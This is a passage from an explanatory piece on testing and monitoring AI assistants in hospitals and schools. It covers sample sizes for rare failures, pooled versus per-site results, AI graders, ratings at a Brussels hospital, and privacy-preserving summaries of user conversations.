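A group of school districts could copy MedPerf's design. Each district would run the tutor on stored conversations and report how often it gave away an answer or failed to alert staff. Under the teachers' union standard, a district could still run the test itself, but the provider might not be allowed to use the scores to improve the tutor.

Unlike medical images, stored conversations depend on what the old tutor said. If the new tutor had replied differently, the pupil would have written something else next. A replay can therefore check individual replies, but not whether the new tutor would have got a worried pupil to open up over ten minutes.

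### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose clinicians at one hospital check 300 of the assistant's drafts and find no dangerous ones. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault may simply not have come up. If the assistant fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* for which this chance is below 5%, which gives

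$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model handles 300 test cases without a failure, the test rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be close to 1%.

| Clean cases | Highest failure rate still possible | Time for one hospital with 6,000 admissions a year | Time for ten such hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 18 days | 2 days |
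| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 months | 18 days |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 years | 6 months |

Hospitals often test far fewer cases. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that has run inside Hokkaido University Hospital's network since September 2026. Before launch, the team ran 13 work scenarios four times each to check that the system used the right components, and it did so every time in 12 of them. This is a sensible check that the software works, but even 52 clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.6%. Four runs of one scenario also provide less evidence about rare faults than four different cases.

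The formula also assumes that the clinicians grading the drafts notice every failure. If they miss half of them, 300 cases with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above 2%.

A bigger problem is that most discharges are routine. If 1 patient in 100 has failing kidneys, a random sample of 300 will include about three. Even if the assistant handles all three safely, its failure rate in that group could still be 63%. The hospital would do better to pick 300 patients with failing kidneys. If the assistant handles all of them safely, its failure rate in that group is below about 1%. Because the group makes up 1% of patients, failures of this kind would then affect fewer than about 1 discharge in 10,000. To learn this from a random sample, clinicians would have to grade about 30,000 drafts instead of 300.

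Finding those 300 patients still means searching 30,000 discharges. One hospital would need five years of records, some written under old guidelines, while ten hospitals together would need six months. This is the strongest statistical reason for hospitals to test together. But a test on a chosen group does not measure dangers nobody thought to look for, so the hospitals should also grade some random drafts.

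### When an average hides one hospital

Pooling scores can also conceal a fault. Suppose ten hospitals each check 300 drafts, nine find no failures, and the tenth finds nine.

| | Failures | Observed rate | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine hospitals | 0 of 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| The tenth hospital | 9 of 300 | 3.0% | About 5% |
| All ten together | 9 of 3,000 | 0.3% | About 0.5% |

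If the hospitals had agreed to release any assistant that fails in fewer than 1% of cases, the pooled result would pass easily, but patients at the tenth hospital would get a dangerous draft about once in every 33 discharges. The coordinators should therefore set a failure limit for each site as well as for the average.

A bad result at one site can also be bad luck. If the true failure rate were 1% everywhere, there would be a 29% chance that at least one of the ten hospitals recorded seven or more failures, but only about a 4% chance that at least one recorded nine or more. The tenth hospital can check whether its result was bad luck by grading another 300 drafts, and its staff can read the failures to see whether they have something in common.

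The coordinators will only know about the tenth hospital if it reports its score. In MedPerf, each site sees its results before deciding whether to upload them, and a hospital might prefer to withhold an embarrassing score. The hospitals could agree before the test that they will all report, or the coordinators could at least publish how many sites withheld a score.

### Who writes the test and who grades it

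OpenAI wrote HealthBench, a benchmark used to compare models, including OpenAI's own. *MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that provides a benchmark also sells a model. A hospital that spends a year building an assistant and then writes the test for it may have the same conflict.

Testing a model against private records adds the danger that the answers treated as correct can be wrong. If the hospital with the outdated letter template uses its old letters as the correct answers, the assistant will get full marks for recommending the old dose of the blood thinner. An outside pharmacist could prevent this without seeing any records by writing a scoring rule that states the current dose for each level of kidney function.

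Clinicians don't have time to grade thousands of drafts, so most teams use AI models. In MedHELM, three models rated each written answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Their agreement with clinicians was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models can stand in for clinicians. The evidence is thin, with only 56 answers, and the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.69. On notes from medical visits, the models agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other. All three graders were also among the nine models being tested, so each graded its own answers.

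A hospital can check a grading model cheaply by having two clinicians grade a few hundred of the same drafts, including some in which staff have planted errors. If the model misses a fifth of the planted errors, the hospital can account for that when it calculates the failure rate.

Outsiders who want to verify a score have fewer options. *InclusionMed* found that only 104 of 388 public tests had published enough material for someone else to run them directly. When a test uses private records, outsiders can read the code but not the cases. Protected hardware can prove that the agreed code produced the score. Since August 2026, MedPerf can run on such hardware in Google's cloud, where neither Google nor the other participants can see the records or the model. In the same month, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations, which hide the evaluator's questions from Google and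 the weights of its Gemini models from the evaluator.

This could help a hospital test a commercial model whose developer will not share the weights. The hospital would still have to upload encrypted records to a computer it doesn't own, and its lawyers would have to decide whether that counts as a disclosure. Neither these arrangements nor the secure environments of the European Health Data Space can show that the hospital recorded the right answers. To check that, a regulator has to send someone to read a sample of the cases on site.

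### A hospital assistant in daily use

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) gives the fullest published account of a hospital monitoring its own assistant. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels installed Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, on its own $400,000 server. Staff open the assistant inside the patient's electronic record, and it answers from that record, the hospital's documents and medical literature. No patient data leaves the hospital's infrastructure.

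The hospital first ran a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, 18 of whom used the assistant every day. It then opened the system to physicians, nurses and students. Users could rate any answer, choose a reason and add a comment.

| | Pilot, one month | Routine use, May to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
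| Positive and negative ratings | 25 and 22 | 90 and 100 |

Griot and colleagues think the volunteers in the pilot gave more feedback because they were enthusiastic and knew the team was studying them. They conclude that a hospital cannot rely on ratings alone to supervise a system in routine use.

A rough calculation shows why. If the assistant makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 2,000 answers, staff at Saint-Luc would have received about ten dangerous answers in those five months. If they rated these as rarely as other answers, the chance that even one of the ten was rated would be about 10%. Users probably rate answers with obvious errors more often, but dangerous errors are often hard to spot.

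A thumbs-up in the pilot's ratings can also be misleading. One physician approved an answer and then commented that it had described an eye operation incorrectly. Another reported that the assistant had made up a plan to consider palliative care, but added that the plan was real, though nobody had written it down. The most common complaint was that the assistant had left something out, which users can notice only if they already know the record. Physicians gave no feedback on any of the 73 conversations in which they used the assistant to draft notes, the use closest to a discharge assistant.

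When the hospital changes the model, it tests the new one on MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, and on its own tasks. A group of physicians then tries it in practice before everyone else does. The exam adds little, since good models already get nearly every question right. The physicians' trial is more useful, though it faces the same problem of getting them to report what they see.

The hospital could survey everyone who uses the model. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* describes a pilot at Bonn in which all 22 participants answered questions about quality and critical errors. They rated the assistant's translations of reports 9.5 out of 10 and its drafted conclusions 6. But the paper covers only seven days, and few hospitals could survey a thousand busy people every week.

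Griot and colleagues suggest having staff review a random sample of conversations and having a second model look for answers that seem unsafe. Random review is unbiased but slow to find rare errors. If 1 in 2,000 answers contains an error, a reviewer who reads 500 has a 22% chance of finding one. A second model can check every conversation, and staff can then read what it flags. The hospital could also record how much clinicians change each draft before signing it, which takes no extra effort from them. If they keep adding the same warning about ibuprofen, the assistant is probably leaving it out.

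### Summaries of conversations that nobody reads

Staff at a hospital may read its conversations, but the developer usually may not. A developer that serves hundreds of institutions therefore needs a way to learn what is going wrong without opening individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has AI models do the reading:

1. A model goes through each conversation and notes a few features, such as the user's request and the language, leaving out personal details.
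2. Software converts these notes into numbers and groups conversations with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group, again with instructions to leave out anything private.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining summaries for identifying details.
5. The system arranges the groups by subject, and analysts browse the summaries.

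Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that a developer can use Clio to learn what people mostly use a model for. But a system could score just as well while missing every topic that appears in only a handful of conversations.

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions and on filters catching their mistakes, with no mathematical guarantee. Urania, a system Google researchers introduced in 2025, provides one. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, takes a few keywords from each conversation, counts them within each group and adds noise to the counts. A model then writes each group's summary from the most common keywords, without access to the conversations.

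In some comparisons with a simplified version of Clio, AI judges preferred Urania's summaries up to 70% of the time, perhaps because common keywords make a summary clear and focused. In a privacy test, an attacker trying to tell whether a sensitive conversation was in the data scored about 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. Stronger privacy makes the summaries less detailed, with fewer and broader topics.

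Saint-Luc used a much simpler method to study its own traffic. Its model sorted conversations by purpose, using only the user's first message and an automatically generated title. It classified 37% as searches for a specific fact and 21% as requests to write notes. The method excluded the answers to protect patients' anonymity, so it could not detect errors in them.

### A fault that affects 12 pupils

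Suppose 20,000 pupils use the school tutor, and its developer sees summaries only of groups with at least 50 users. In one month, 12 pupils hint that they are afraid to go home, like the boy who wants to stay in the warm library. The tutor steers each of them back to fractions.

If the system puts the 12 in a group of their own, it discards the group and the developer sees nothing. If it adds them to a larger group, such as 400 pupils who mention their families while doing homework, the 12 make up only 3% of it, and the summary will describe the other 97%. The tutor could repeat this mistake every month, and the reports would look normal.

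The developer could lower the limit to ten users. The group would then appear, but with only 12 frightened children in one district, a teacher could guess who some of them are. Differential privacy can show groups smaller than 50, but it would usually hide this one. The system adds noise to each group's size and publishes only groups whose noisy size is above a threshold. With ε = 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a group that contains a single pupil, the threshold is about 14, so a group of 12 would appear about 6% of the time.

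Small counts are easier to publish if someone decides in advance what to count. The district could choose to count pupils who hint at danger without triggering an alert. The name of the category then reveals nothing about any pupil, so the system can publish even a small count with noise added. At ε = 1, the published count would be within three of the true one about 95% of the time, provided each pupil is counted only once. A result between 9 and 15 would be enough to start an investigation. However, each monthly count uses up more of the privacy budget.

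A program still has to recognise the hints. If it catches all 12 pupils but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will report about 212 pupils, and nobody could tell from that number that anything was wrong. The district's own child protection staff would therefore have to read the flagged conversations, though the safety exception in the teachers' union standard might let the provider run the program that flags them. One person could read the roughly ten conversations flagged each school day. That person could then tell the developer that the tutor misses indirect hints about home, and the developer could act on this without receiving any transcripts.
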